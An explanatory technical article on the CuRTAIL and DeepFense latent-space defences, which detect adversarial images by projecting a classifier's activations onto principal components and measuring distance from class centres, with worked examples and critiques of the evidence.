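# Latent-space defences against adversarial examples using dense layers and principal component projection

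## Adversarial examples and checking a network from the inside

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a neural network misclassifies it. The standard case is an altered image that looks the same as the original to a person but gets a wrong label from the network. A latent-space defence tries to detect such inputs by examining the intermediate numbers the network computes. The most fully developed design comes from a group at the University of California San Diego, which published it under the names CuRTAIL and DeepFense. A separate module compresses the intermediate numbers for an incoming image to a few coordinates and flags the image if they lie far from where normal images of the predicted class fall.

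### From pixels to activations

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels becomes 784 values between 0 and 1, and a colour image has three values per pixel. The network passes this list through a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write the chain as

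$$F = \text{softmax} \circ F_n \circ \cdots \circ F_1 .$$

In a dense, or fully connected, layer, every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs plus a constant. A non-linear function usually follows, most often one that replaces negative values with zero. Convolutional layers slide one small grid of weights across the image, so they respond to the same local pattern wherever it occurs. Pooling layers shrink the result, typically by keeping the largest value in each small block. The softmax function converts the last layer's scores into a positive number for each class, with all the numbers summing to 1, and the network predicts the class with the largest number. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which measures the gap between the outputs and the correct labels.

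An intermediate layer's outputs for a given image are called the image's activations, or latent representation. One network in *CuRTAIL*, by Rouhani, Samragh and colleagues (2017), reduces 784 pixel values to 300 numbers, then 100, then 10 class scores. Its second-to-last layer therefore represents each image as a point in a 100-dimensional space, where images of the same class tend to cluster.

Reading those 100 numbers one at a time would miss much of the information in them. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the images that most strongly activated a single unit with those that scored highest along a random combination of units. The images within each set shared recognisable features to a similar degree, which suggests that the information is in the space as a whole. Principal component analysis (PCA) treats the space as a whole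 by finding the direction in which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. A vector's coordinates along the first few directions often describe it well. Each coordinate is a weighted sum of activations, so a dense layer can compute the projection.

### Small changes that flip the answer

Szegedy and colleagues were also the first to report adversarial examples in deep image networks. For an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they searched for the smallest change $r$ such that the network labels $x + r$ as $l$ and every pixel stays in its valid range. On handwritten digits, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. The direction of the change therefore matters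 far more than its size. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely separate data. This is a problem for any defence that uses a second network to check the first, since the same image may fool both.

*Safe Machine Learning and Defeating Adversarial Attacks*, a 2018 magazine article by Rouhani, Samragh and colleagues, sets three conditions for an adversarial example: the main model classifies the original correctly, it misclassifies the altered version, and a human cannot perceive the change. Human perception is hard to express mathematically, so researchers use a distance between the two images instead. The $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any one pixel, the $L_2$ distance is the Euclidean length of the change, $\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)^2}$, and the $L_0$ distance is the number of altered pixels. These distances can differ sharply.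 Turning one black pixel white gives a distance of 1 in both $L_\infty$ and $L_2$, while shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives 0.1 in $L_\infty$ and 2.8 in $L_2$. Carlini and Wagner accept that no such measure matches human judgement perfectly.

Five attacks recur in the tests of CuRTAIL and DeepFense.

- The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss: $x' = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L)$.
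- The basic iterative method, from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio's *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), takes many smaller steps of this kind and clips the result so that no pixel strays beyond a fixed limit.
- JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack of Papernot and colleagues in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), alters only the few pixels with the most influence on the output, and in its original tests succeeded 97% of the time while changing about 4% of them.
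- DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, pretends that the boundaries between classes are flat, steps towards the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes.
- The Carlini-Wagner $L_2$ attack runs a full optimisation that trades the length of the change against how decisively the wrong class wins, with a setting for the attacker's desired confidence.

All five rely on gradients, so in their basic form they require access to the main model's weights. An adaptive attack also uses full knowledge of the defence. The labels for these situations vary between sources. In the DeepFense paper, "black-box" describes an attacker who is unaware of the defence, whereas the magazine article defines it as an attacker who also knows nothing about the main model.

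### The test images and how to score a detector

MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale handwritten digits, 10,000 of them set aside for testing. SVHN contains small colour photographs of house numbers. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten categories, such as frogs, ships and trucks. ImageNet has over 15 million labelled photographs, and researchers usually work with 1,000 of its classes. Rouhani and colleagues used ten of those, including tench, black swan and water tower, to keep the computation manageable. Their ImageNet results are therefore for a much easier problem than the usual 1,000-class task.

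At a given threshold, a detector has a detection rate, the share of adversarial inputs it flags, and a false-alarm rate, the share of normal inputs it flags by mistake. A 5% false-alarm rate means wrongly flagging 500 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits. A stricter threshold raises both rates. Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it (AUC) is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. The AUC equals the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen adversarial input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Because the AUC averages over all thresholds, a detector can have a high AUC and still catch few adversarial inputs at the low false-alarm rates that users would tolerate.

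### Three kinds of response

The most direct defence against adversarial examples is to train a more robust model. Goodfellow and colleagues added adversarial examples to the training data, which cut the error rate on fast-gradient-sign images from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network's average confidence on the examples it still misclassified was 81.4%. Another training method, defensive distillation, trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. It cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner later devised attacks that succeeded against it on every image.

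Another defence, cleaning, leaves the classifier unchanged and removes the adversarial change before it does harm. It usually relies on an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild normal images. The same operation can be applied to the activations inside the classifier. In the CuRTAIL paper, Rouhani and colleagues cite earlier work in which a denoiser and classifier together were no harder to attack than the classifier alone, because an attacker can treat the pair as one longer network.

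A detection defence refuses suspicious inputs instead of trying to recover their correct labels. This in effect adds a "don't know" class and leaves the main model's weights unchanged. The main model therefore loses no accuracy, which Rouhani and colleagues present as an escape from the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The system as a whole still has this trade-off, because users get no answer when the detector wrongly refuses a normal image.

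### The "rarely explored regions" hypothesis

Latent defenders rely on the assumption that adversarial inputs land in particular regions of a network's activation space. *DeepFense* (Rouhani, Samragh and colleagues, 2017) attributes the weakness of neural networks to "rarely-explored sub-spaces" of this space. Because activation vectors have many dimensions and labelled data is limited, training covers only a small part of the space and does little to determine the network's behaviour elsewhere.

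The magazine article illustrates this with two classes of points that a single coordinate separates perfectly. With a second coordinate, many different boundary lines separate the training points without error, though some run much closer to the data than others. An attacker can move a point along a coordinate that is irrelevant to its true class, through a region with no training data, until it crosses the boundary. If adversarial examples generally arise this way, a statistical description of where normal activations fall should be enough to detect them. The defender would not need adversarial examples for training, and the defence should work against attacks that have not been invented yet.

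Szegedy and colleagues had already proposed a forerunner of this idea, suggesting that adversarial examples occupy low-probability "pockets" that random sampling almost never hits. Goodfellow and colleagues disagreed and offered one of several rival explanations, that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. If each of the $n$ pixels in a weighted sum $w \cdot x$ shifts by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum increases by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. With 784 pixels, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $m = 0.1$, the increase is 7.84, a large effect from tiny changes. On this account, adversarial examples fill broad regions, which would explain why they are so common and why they transfer between networks.

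Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, replied that the original sum $w \cdot x$ also grows with the number of pixels, so the perturbation's effect relative to that sum does not change. When they enlarged MNIST images from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200, a linear classifier became no easier to fool. They propose that real data fills only a thin sheet within the space of all images. The class boundary extends beyond the sheet and can lean close to it, so that a short step off the sheet crosses the boundary. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) lists the competing accounts and finds that none gives a simple, intuitive explanation that experiments can test.

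A detector can work whichever of these explanations is correct. The CuRTAIL paper attributes adversarial examples to linear behaviour and to insufficient regularisation, meaning that training puts too few constraints on what a network learns from its labelled data. The defence requires only that, once the main model has assigned an adversarial input to a class, the input's activations lie where normal members of that class are rare. This condition is compatible with pockets, broad linear regions and tilted boundaries.

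The magazine article by Rouhani and colleagues offers some direct support. They measured how far activations in an MNIST network lay from the centre of the predicted class. Images altered by the fast gradient sign method tended to lie further out than normal ones, but the two groups overlapped enough that a simple distance threshold would have produced many false alarms. The group therefore trains a separate defender whose classes form tighter clusters. Earlier work by Goodfellow and colleagues also supports the idea. They tested a radial basis function network, which is confident only near learned centres. The attack still fooled it on 55.4% of MNIST images, but its average confidence on those mistakes was 1.2%, against 60.6% on clean images. Such networks generalise poorly as classifiers, though that matters less for a module used only to flag suspicious inputs.

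The clearest evidence against the hypothesis would be adversarial inputs whose activations are as close to the wrong class's centre as those of genuine members, especially if an attacker could find such inputs at will. A high false-alarm rate on new normal images would also count against it, because it would mean that ordinary data falls in the "rare" regions too. An early experiment also gives reason for caution about relying on knowledge of the distribution of normal data. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a classifier that also models the distribution of its inputs, and it misclassified 97.5% of the altered MNIST images. That classifier could not refuse an input, however, so the result is only indirect evidence about detectors.

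The hypothesis is also somewhat hard to test. Nobody can map density exactly in a space of hundreds of dimensions, so the defenders approximate it by distance from a class centre. A missed attack might therefore reflect a poor approximation rather than a false hypothesis. Rouhani and colleagues report that the adversarial digits their system misses are mostly ambiguous, such as a 4 that could pass for a 9, and they suggest a stricter definition of "adversarial" that would exclude them. This is reasonable for digits that people also misread, but applying the definition loosely would also exclude misses that should count as evidence against the hypothesis.

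### The CuRTAIL and DeepFense papers, and the path from image to alarm

Bita Darvish Rouhani, Mohammad Samragh, Tara Javidi and Farinaz Koushanfar released the CuRTAIL preprint in 2017. It tested one defender on the image and one on the activations. Joined by Mojan Javaheripi, the group reworked the preprint as DeepFense, which ran up to 16 defenders on programmable chips, and presented it at the International Conference on Computer-Aided Design (ICCAD) in 2018. The magazine article and Rouhani's dissertation, *Succinct and Assured Machine Learning*, which has a chapter on DeepFense, also came out that year. The journal version, *CuRTAIL*, went online in September 2020 and appeared in the March-April 2021 issue of *IEEE Transactions on Dependable and Secure Computing*. All of these use the name "modular robust redundancy" for the method.

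In the DeepFense version, an image of a handwritten digit travels as follows.

1. The main model classifies the image, say as a 7.
2. The same image enters a latent defender. This is a copy of the main model that the designers have retrained to pull the classes apart, so the check runs on the copy's activations and never touches the main model's own. At one chosen layer, often the second-to-last, the defender scales the activation vector to length 1.
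3. A dense layer projects that vector onto its principal components. For MNIST this reduces 500 numbers to 10.
4. The defender measures the distance from the resulting point to the class centre for 7s, which is the one step that has to wait for the main model's answer. It flags the image if the distance exceeds a threshold. The operator sets the threshold through a security parameter, the percentage of normal training images it should reject.
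5. An input defender examines the picture itself. It tries to rebuild the image from small patches typical of 7s, and flags it if the reconstruction is poor.
6. A final rule combines the yes-or-no verdicts of all the defenders into a probability that the image is adversarial, and the system raises the alarm at 0.5 or above.

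## Training a defender network to separate the classes

The designers retrain a latent defender's copy of the main model so that normal and adversarial inputs overlap less in their distances from the class centres. Rouhani and colleagues model each class as a Gaussian distribution, a cloud of points that is densest at its centre, and the whole layer as a mixture of these distributions. They train the defender once, before the system goes into use.

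### Copying the main model and rescaling one layer

The designers first copy the main model, including its trained weights. In her dissertation, Rouhani argues that a defender with the same architecture is well suited to the main model's vulnerabilities. Copying the weights also lets retraining start from a working classifier. Besides the extra computation needed to run a second network, the drawback is that the two networks are identical at first, so any image that fools one also fools the other, and the defender becomes an independent check only to the extent that retraining changes it.

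The designers then insert a normalisation layer at the point they want to check. It divides each activation vector by its Euclidean length:

$$f(x) = \frac{a(x)}{\|a(x)\|_2},$$

where $a(x)$ is the original vector for image $x$. Every result has length 1 and therefore lies on a unit sphere, which in two dimensions is a circle. The vector $(4, 3)$ has length 5 and becomes $(0.8, 0.6)$. The vector $(8, 6)$ becomes the same point, because only direction survives the division. A change that merely stretched or shrank the activations would therefore escape this check.

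Rouhani and colleagues call the normalisation crucial because it reduces the effect of over-fitting to training images whose activations correlate strongly with the network's weights. They chose Euclidean length to match the Gaussian model, although their software accepts other norms. Normalisation also makes distances easy to interpret. Two points on the sphere at an angle $\theta$ to each other have a squared distance of $2 - 2\cos\theta$, which is 0 for the same direction, 2 for a right angle and 4 for opposite directions.

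### The three terms of the added loss

The copy then goes through fine-tuning, which means further training from its existing weights. It keeps the usual classification loss, cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The designers add a second loss:

$$L_+ = \gamma\Big[\,\|C^{y^*} - f(x)\|_2^2 \;-\; \sum_{i \neq y^*}\|C^i - f(x)\|_2^2 \;+\; \sum_i \big(\|C^i\|_2 - 1\big)^2\Big].$$

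Here $y^*$ is the image's true class, $C^i$ is the centre of class $i$, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the added loss. Each centre starts as the average activation of its class. Training then adjusts the centres together with the network's weights.

The first term is the squared distance from the image's activation to its own class centre. Reducing it draws the members of a class together, which no other term in the added loss does. If a class is scattered, the threshold must be loose enough to accept its members, which also lets more adversarial inputs through.

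The second term has a minus sign, so the loss falls as the activation moves away from the other classes' centres. Without this term, the added loss would reach its minimum of zero if all activations and centres were at the same point on the sphere. Cross-entropy would prevent this, because later layers cannot tell images apart if their activations are identical. But the clusters could still be close together, and a small change to an image might then move its activations from one cluster into another.

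The third term penalises centres whose length differs from one. Rouhani and colleagues included it because the first two terms can fall without limit if the centres move towards infinity. With ten equally common classes, each centre is correct for a tenth of the images and wrong for the rest, so for a centre of length $R$, the squared-length part of the first two terms averages $0.1R^2 - 0.9R^2 = -0.8R^2$ per image. Lengthening the centres would therefore lower the loss without separating the activations any better.

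The activations would have the same problem without the normalisation layer. Each image adds one squared distance to the loss and subtracts nine, which leaves a term of $-8\|f(x)\|_2^2$. The network could then reduce the loss by producing larger activations, and the third term would not prevent this because it applies only to the centres.

Rouhani and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.01 for all their datasets and used the same optimiser as for the main model. They cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight adjustment, to a tenth of its original value because the copied weights were already a fairly good solution.

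### An example with two classes

Suppose that an image belongs to class A, that the centres of A and B are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and that the normalised activation is $(0.8, 0.6)$. The squared distance to A's centre is $0.2^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.40$, and the squared distance to B's centre is $0.8^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.80$. Both centres have length one, so the third term is 0. The added loss is therefore $0.01 \times (0.40 - 0.80) = -0.004$. Moving the activation around the circle while the centres stay fixed gives these values:

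| Activation of the class A image | Squared distance to A | Squared distance to B | Added loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.80 | 0.40 | +0.004 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.40 | 0.80 | −0.004 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 2.00 | −0.020 |
| (0.71, −0.71) | 0.59 | 3.41 | −0.028 |

These values are small compared with the classification loss. If the copy gives the correct class a probability of 90%, the cross-entropy is about 0.105, or 26 times the added loss at $(0.8, 0.6)$. Fine-tuning therefore rearranges the activations while the copy still works as a classifier.

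The last row of the table shows that the loss is not lowest at the image's own centre. At $(1, 0)$, moving the activation away from B can lower the loss by more than moving it away from A raises it. This conflict disappears if the centres also move until they are opposite each other, at $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, because the point closest to A is then also the point furthest from B.

With ten classes the imbalance is larger, because each image has one centre pulling it in and nine pushing it away. With centres of length one, the expression in square brackets is −20 if the ten classes are evenly spread and every image sits on its own centre. It falls to −32 if all the activations sit at one point and all ten centres sit at the opposite point, which would be useless for detection. The added loss therefore cannot separate the classes on its own. Cross-entropy rules out the useless arrangement by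 requiring the copy to tell the classes apart, and starting each centre at its class average gives training a sensible starting point.

The third term also penalises long centres without fixing their length $R$ at one. Adding $(R - 1)^2$ to the $-0.8R^2$ from the other terms gives a minimum at $R = 5$, ignoring the parts that depend on the centre's direction. How far the centres lengthen depends on how long the fine-tuning runs. The effect on detection should be limited, because the squared distance from a point on the unit sphere to a centre of length $R$ is $1 + R^2 - 2R\cos\theta$. For any one class, this distance ranks images by their angle $\theta$ from the centre, whatever $R$ is.

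### Class labels but no adversarial examples

All versions of the work describe this training as "unsupervised", which Rouhani and colleagues define in the journal version as using no adversarial samples to train the defenders. In machine learning the word usually means training without labels, but the defender's training uses class labels throughout. Cross-entropy compares the copy's prediction with the true class, and the added loss uses the true class to determine which centre should attract the image and which should repel it.

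In their magazine article, Rouhani and colleagues contrast defenders that learn only from normal images with defences that add noisy or adversarial images to the training set. They argue that defences trained this second way are tailored to the kinds of change in the training data and only partly stop others. Learning only from normal images avoids this bias towards known attacks, but does not guarantee protection against new ones.

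Rouhani fits the networks and centres without adversarial examples. In the DeepFense version, however, Rouhani later generates adversarial images to estimate how much each defender's alarm should count when the system combines the alarms.

The true label is available only during training. For a new image, the main model's prediction takes its place.

### Choosing which layer to check

The designers also have to decide which layer to normalise and retrain. The CuRTAIL preprint bases this choice on the main model's weights. A small change to an image can grow as it passes through the network, and Rouhani and colleagues define a layer's instability as the greatest growth it can cause:

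$$S_l = \sup_{r \neq 0} \frac{\|f_l(x_l + r) - f_l(x_l)\|}{\|r\|}.$$

Here $f_l$ is the operation of layer $l$, $x_l$ is its input and $r$ is the change to that input. Sup means the smallest upper bound on the ratio. For the weighted sums in a dense layer with weight matrix $\theta_l$, the ratio equals $\|\theta_l r\| / \|r\|$ and cannot exceed the norm of the matrix. The preprint treats a convolutional layer the same way after rearranging its weights. Following Szegedy and colleagues, it multiplies the instabilities of successive layers to describe the instability of the whole network.

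A weight matrix stretches some directions more than others. Its spectrum is the list of these stretching factors, which the preprint calls eigenvalues and writes as $e_1, e_2$ and so on, with $e_1$ the largest. For a layer with different numbers of inputs and outputs, the corresponding quantities are singular values. The preprint ranks layers by the share of the total that belongs to the largest factor, which it calls the Spectral Energy Factor:

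$$\text{SEF}(\theta_l) = \frac{|e_1|}{\sum_i |e_i|}.$$

A layer with factors 6, 2, 1 and 1 scores 0.6 and one with factors 3, 3, 2 and 2 scores 0.3, so the first would receive a defender before the second. The system can go only as far down the ranking as the user's limit on running time allows.

The score measures how unevenly a layer stretches its inputs, not how much. Multiplying the second layer's factors by ten gives 30, 30, 20 and 20. Its score is still 0.3, but it can now amplify a change by a factor of up to 30, five times the maximum for the layer that scores 0.6.

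Even the worst-case amplification is only a rough guide to where an attack will show. A layer reaches its maximum only if the incoming change lines up with its most sensitive direction, as Rouhani and colleagues acknowledge. The attacker controls only the image, and earlier layers transform the change before it reaches that layer. Multiplying the maxima of several layers makes the estimate even looser. For example, if one layer stretches the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second unchanged, and the next layer does the reverse, the product of their maxima is 100, but together they stretch any change by at most 10.

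Detection also depends on where the changed activations land. If a layer amplifies a change greatly, the image's activations may land in the middle of the wrong class's cluster, where a defender would accept the image. A modest amplification may leave another image's activations between clusters, where a defender would flag it. The weights alone are not enough to tell these cases apart, because they do not specify where the activations of normal images fall.

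For the main CuRTAIL tests, Rouhani and colleagues placed one latent defender at the last hidden layer, which has 100 outputs in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and 1,024 in the ImageNet network. In later tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, they attached 16 defenders to the second-to-last layer. These results therefore provide evidence about checking a layer close to the output, but very little evidence about whether the spectral ranking picks the best layer. The preprint also reports that adding checkpoints at intermediate layers improved detection on MNIST, but extra checks could help regardless of the order in which they were added.

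### Distances before and after retraining on MNIST

Rouhani and colleagues plotted how far the activations of MNIST digits in the second-to-last layer lay from their class centres, before and after fine-tuning. They compared normal digits with digits altered by the fast gradient sign method at several strengths. After fine-tuning, the normal digits clustered near their class centres, and the adversarial digits formed a largely separate group further out. In their magazine article, they show a similar contrast between the main model and a trained defender, and conclude that the defender can detect adversarial digits with a small probability of false alarms.

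The magazine article compares two networks, so the normalisation layer and the new loss may both contribute to the improvement. The preprint compares the same defender before and after fine-tuning. Because the designers insert the normalisation layer before fine-tuning, the preprint's plots are better evidence for the effect of the loss, but they show only the combined effect of its three terms, not how much each contributes.

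Both comparisons also use MNIST, the simplest of the group's datasets, and the fast gradient sign method, which Rouhani and colleagues note makes larger changes to an image than JSMA, DeepFool or the Carlini-Wagner attack. Despite the clear separation here, the clusters may be less distinct in a network for colour photographs, and subtler attacks may leave activations closer to the centres.

An adversarial image can end up far from the predicted class's centre in two ways. Its activations may fall in a sparse region between clusters, as the "rarely explored regions" hypothesis predicts. Alternatively, the attack may fool the main model but not the retrained copy, which then places the image among the normal members of its true class. In the two-class example, suppose the main model classifies the class A image as B while the copy still places it at $(0.8, 0.6)$. Its squared distance from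 B's centre is 0.80, whereas a typical B close to that centre might have a squared distance of 0.01. The defender would raise an alarm even if $(0.8, 0.6)$ were an ordinary position for an A.

The group's evidence points to both explanations. Their plots of MNIST activations show most adversarial digits in regions with few training images, which supports the hypothesis. They also report that adversarial images made for the main model do not transfer to the defenders, which suggests that disagreement between the two networks contributes to detection. An attacker who knows only about the main model has no reason to prevent that disagreement, but one who also has the defender's weights can search for an image that fools both networks.

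## Principal component projection and its form as a dense layer

A DeepFense latent defender projects an activation vector onto a few principal components before measuring the vector's distance from the class centre. Rouhani and colleagues give three reasons for this step. Long vectors take up memory, they require more computation and add delay, and distances become less informative in many dimensions, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality.

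Whether projection saves memory depends on what the defender stores. On MNIST, reducing each vector from 500 numbers to 10 shrinks the ten class centres from 5,000 numbers to 100, but the projection's own 5,000 weights cancel the saving. The balance improves with more classes, or if the defender also stores a covariance matrix for each class to describe its scatter around the centre. Each matrix has 125,250 distinct entries in 500 dimensions and 55 in 10.

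In an idealised case, the members of a class follow a Gaussian distribution around their centre, with a variance of 1 in each of $d$ independent directions. Their squared distance from the centre averages $d$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}$. An attack that shifts an activation by 4 in one direction adds 16 to the average squared distance. In 10 dimensions, the standard deviation is 4.5, so the increase is 3.6 standard deviations and the image stands out. In 500 dimensions, the standard deviation is 32, so the same increase is only half a standard deviation and is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

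### Deriving the projection

Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and PCA finds those directions from normal images. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be their activation vectors, each with $p$ numbers, and let $\mu$ be the average vector. The covariance matrix

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \mu)(x_i - \mu)^\top$$

records how each pair of activations varies together. The coordinate of image $i$ along a direction $w$ of length 1 is $w^\top(x_i - \mu)$. The average square of these coordinates is the variance along $w$, which works out as $w^\top S w$.

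PCA looks for the direction that makes this variance largest. Maximising $w^\top S w$ while holding $w^\top w$ at 1 leads to the condition

$$S w = \lambda w,$$

so $w$ must be an eigenvector of $S$, a direction that the matrix stretches without turning. Multiplying both sides by $w^\top$ shows that the variance along $w$ equals the eigenvalue $\lambda$. The first principal component is therefore the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_1$. The second has the next largest, $\lambda_2$, and lies at right angles to the first, and so on.

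Placing the first $L$ eigenvectors side by side as columns gives a $p \times L$ matrix $W$. If the rows of $X$ are activation vectors with the mean already subtracted, then

$$T = XW$$

contains their new coordinates, $L$ for each image. DeepFense keeps more than 99% of the "energy", a term that usually means variance. On that reading, $L$ is the smallest number for which

$$\frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_L}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_p} \geq 0.99.$$

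The 99% is the share of variance kept across all normal activations, but the defender measures distances within one class. The share kept within a class could be much lower after retraining, which pulls the classes apart. Ten class centres span at most nine directions around their common mean, which may be why ten components are enough on MNIST. If differences between the centres made up 95% of the total variance, the discarded 1% could contain up to a fifth of the variance within classes. The projection would then remove more of the noise that blurs distances, but also more of the space in which an unusual activation might show up.

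### The same operation as a network layer

For a single activation vector $x$, written as a column, the projection has the form of a dense layer, weighted sums plus a constant:

$$t = W^\top(x - \mu) = W^\top x + b, \qquad b = -W^\top\mu.$$

Each output's weights are one eigenvector, and subtracting the mean becomes the layer's constant term. Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) write PCA in this form to place it in front of an image classifier in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*. No non-linear function may follow the layer. Replacing negative coordinates with zero, as hidden layers usually do, would give some different points the same coordinates.

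The formula for DeepFense has no constant term, but this does not affect the distance between an activation $x$ and a class centre $c$ if the defender projects both in the same way, because the mean $\mu$ cancels: $W^\top(x - \mu) - W^\top(c - \mu) = W^\top(x - c)$.

In *Principal Components for Neural Network Initialization*, Nguyen, Phan and colleagues (2025) use the equivalence at the input of a network. They set the first layer's weights to the principal components of the input data and freeze them while the later layers train. While the weights are frozen, the network behaves exactly as if PCA had been applied to the input first. They then unfreeze the weights and train them further. In a latent defender the weights have to stay fixed, because any change would move the projected activations relative to the stored centres and thresholds. Rouhani and colleagues append the projection to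 the defender network to reduce delay, since a chip that already runs dense layers can also run the projection.

A projection can also merge with a linear layer directly before it. If that layer computes $x = Ag + c_0$ from its own input $g$, then

$$W^\top(Ag + c_0 - \mu) = (W^\top A)\,g + W^\top(c_0 - \mu).$$

A layer with 500 outputs followed by a projection to 10 thus becomes a single layer with 10 outputs. This works only if nothing non-linear lies between the two. In DeepFense, every hidden layer replaces negative values with zero, and the defender then divides the vector by its length. For example, if the weighted sums are −1 and 1 and both projection weights are 1, projecting directly gives 0, but zeroing the negative value first gives 1. The defender could divide by the length after the projection, but calculating that length still requires all 500 activations. The projection therefore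 remains a separate layer, unless the designers apply the check to the weighted sums before the non-linear function.

### Evidence in the discarded directions

Let $V$ contain the eigenvectors that the projection leaves out. Since all the eigenvectors are at right angles to one another, Pythagoras' theorem splits the squared distance from a class centre into two parts:

$$\|x - c\|^2 = \|W^\top(x - c)\|^2 + \|V^\top(x - c)\|^2.$$

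The defender measures only the first part. The second, the residual, is never negative, so projection never lengthens a distance. The defender can set the threshold from normal distances measured after projection, so shortening does no harm in itself. It becomes a problem when adversarial inputs lose more of their distance than normal inputs do.

A three-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose the activations of one class have variances of 4, 1 and 0.04 along three components. The first two hold $5/5.04 = 99.2\%$ of the variance, so a rule that keeps 99% of the variance drops the third. The standard deviation along the third component is 0.2, so an attack that shifts an activation by 0.6 in that direction moves it three standard deviations. The table compares three ways of measuring the result for an activation that starts at $(2, 1, 0)$ relative to the class centre.

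| Measure | Before the shift | After the shift |
|---|---:|---:|
| Squared distance on two components | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Squared distance on all three | 5.00 | 5.36 |
| Squared distance on all three, each divided by its variance | 2.00 | 11.00 |

The shift is invisible after projection. Keeping the third component would barely help (second row), because the squared distances of normal members have a standard deviation of 5.8. The shift is visible only in the last measure, the squared Mahalanobis distance $\sum_j y_j^2/\lambda_j$, where $y_j$ is the coordinate along component $j$. If the class is Gaussian, 95% of its members score below 7.8 on this measure, so a defender with a security parameter of 5% would flag the image. Both the projection and the plain distance therefore hide the shift.

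The 2017 CuRTAIL preprint took the discarded directions into account. It used high-dimensional discriminant analysis, which gives each class its own principal subspace and also models the directions at right angles to it. *Parsimonious Mahalanobis Kernel for the Classification of High Dimensional Data* (2012) attributes the model to Bouveyron and colleagues and calls the two parts the signal and noise subspaces. As *High-Dimensional Data Clustering* sets out the underlying Gaussian model, class $i$ has a separate variance $a_{ij}$ for each of its $d_i$ main directions and a single smaller variance $b_i$ for all the others. Apart from terms that are constant for the class, an activation's improbability is then

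$$\sum_{j=1}^{d_i}\frac{y_j^2}{a_{ij}} + \frac{\|r\|^2}{b_i},$$

where $r$ is the part of $x - c$ outside the main subspace. In the example, the shift adds $0.36/0.04 = 9$ to this score. Rouhani and colleagues describe an even simpler version in the preprint, with a spherical distribution in each of the two subspaces, and it too would add 9.

The 2018 version replaced this score with plain distance after projection. This simplified the hardware, but including a residual term could have required little extra computation. By the Pythagorean theorem, the squared residual is the full squared distance minus the squared projected distance, so the defender would not have to compute coordinates along the discarded directions. Using a separate subspace for each class takes more resources, because each subspace needs its own weight matrix. Readers cannot tell from the published detection results how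 much the change mattered, because the two versions also used different networks for MNIST.

Some detectors instead use only the residual. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) measures how much of an activation vector in the second-to-last layer falls outside a learned principal subspace. It uses this to detect out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source than the training data, rather than adversarial ones. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) proves that a residual test can miss points arbitrarily far from all normal data, because any point within the retained subspace has a residual of zero. In the example, an activation at $(20, 0, 0)$ is ten standard deviations from the centre, but its residual is zero. A defender therefore needs to measure distance within the subspace as well as the residual.

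### Where attacks change the pixels

How much the projection loses in practice depends on the directions in which attacks move the activations, but most measurements are of pixels. The principal components of pixels are patterns across a whole image, and the last ones mostly describe fine detail. Several non-linear layers lie between the pixels and the defender's activations, so a change along a minor pixel component can become a change along a major activation component.

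Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, found that adversarial images put unusual weight on the last principal components. They divided each coordinate by its standard deviation and used the variance of an image's later coordinates to detect attacks. They started at the 700th of 784 coordinates for MNIST, the 2,500th of 3,072 for CIFAR-10, and the 10,000th for Tiny-ImageNet. Against the fast gradient sign method, the AUC was 1.00 on all three datasets. Against an iterative attack with smaller steps, it was 1.00 on MNIST, 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 0.92 on Tiny-ImageNet.

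The MNIST result is suspiciously strong. Every digit altered by the fast gradient sign method lay more than ten billion standard deviations from the normal average. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, traced this to the image borders, which are almost always black in normal digits. The last principal components describe those border pixels, so any attack that brightens them slightly produces an enormous score. On CIFAR-10, they found no detectable difference between normal and adversarial images.

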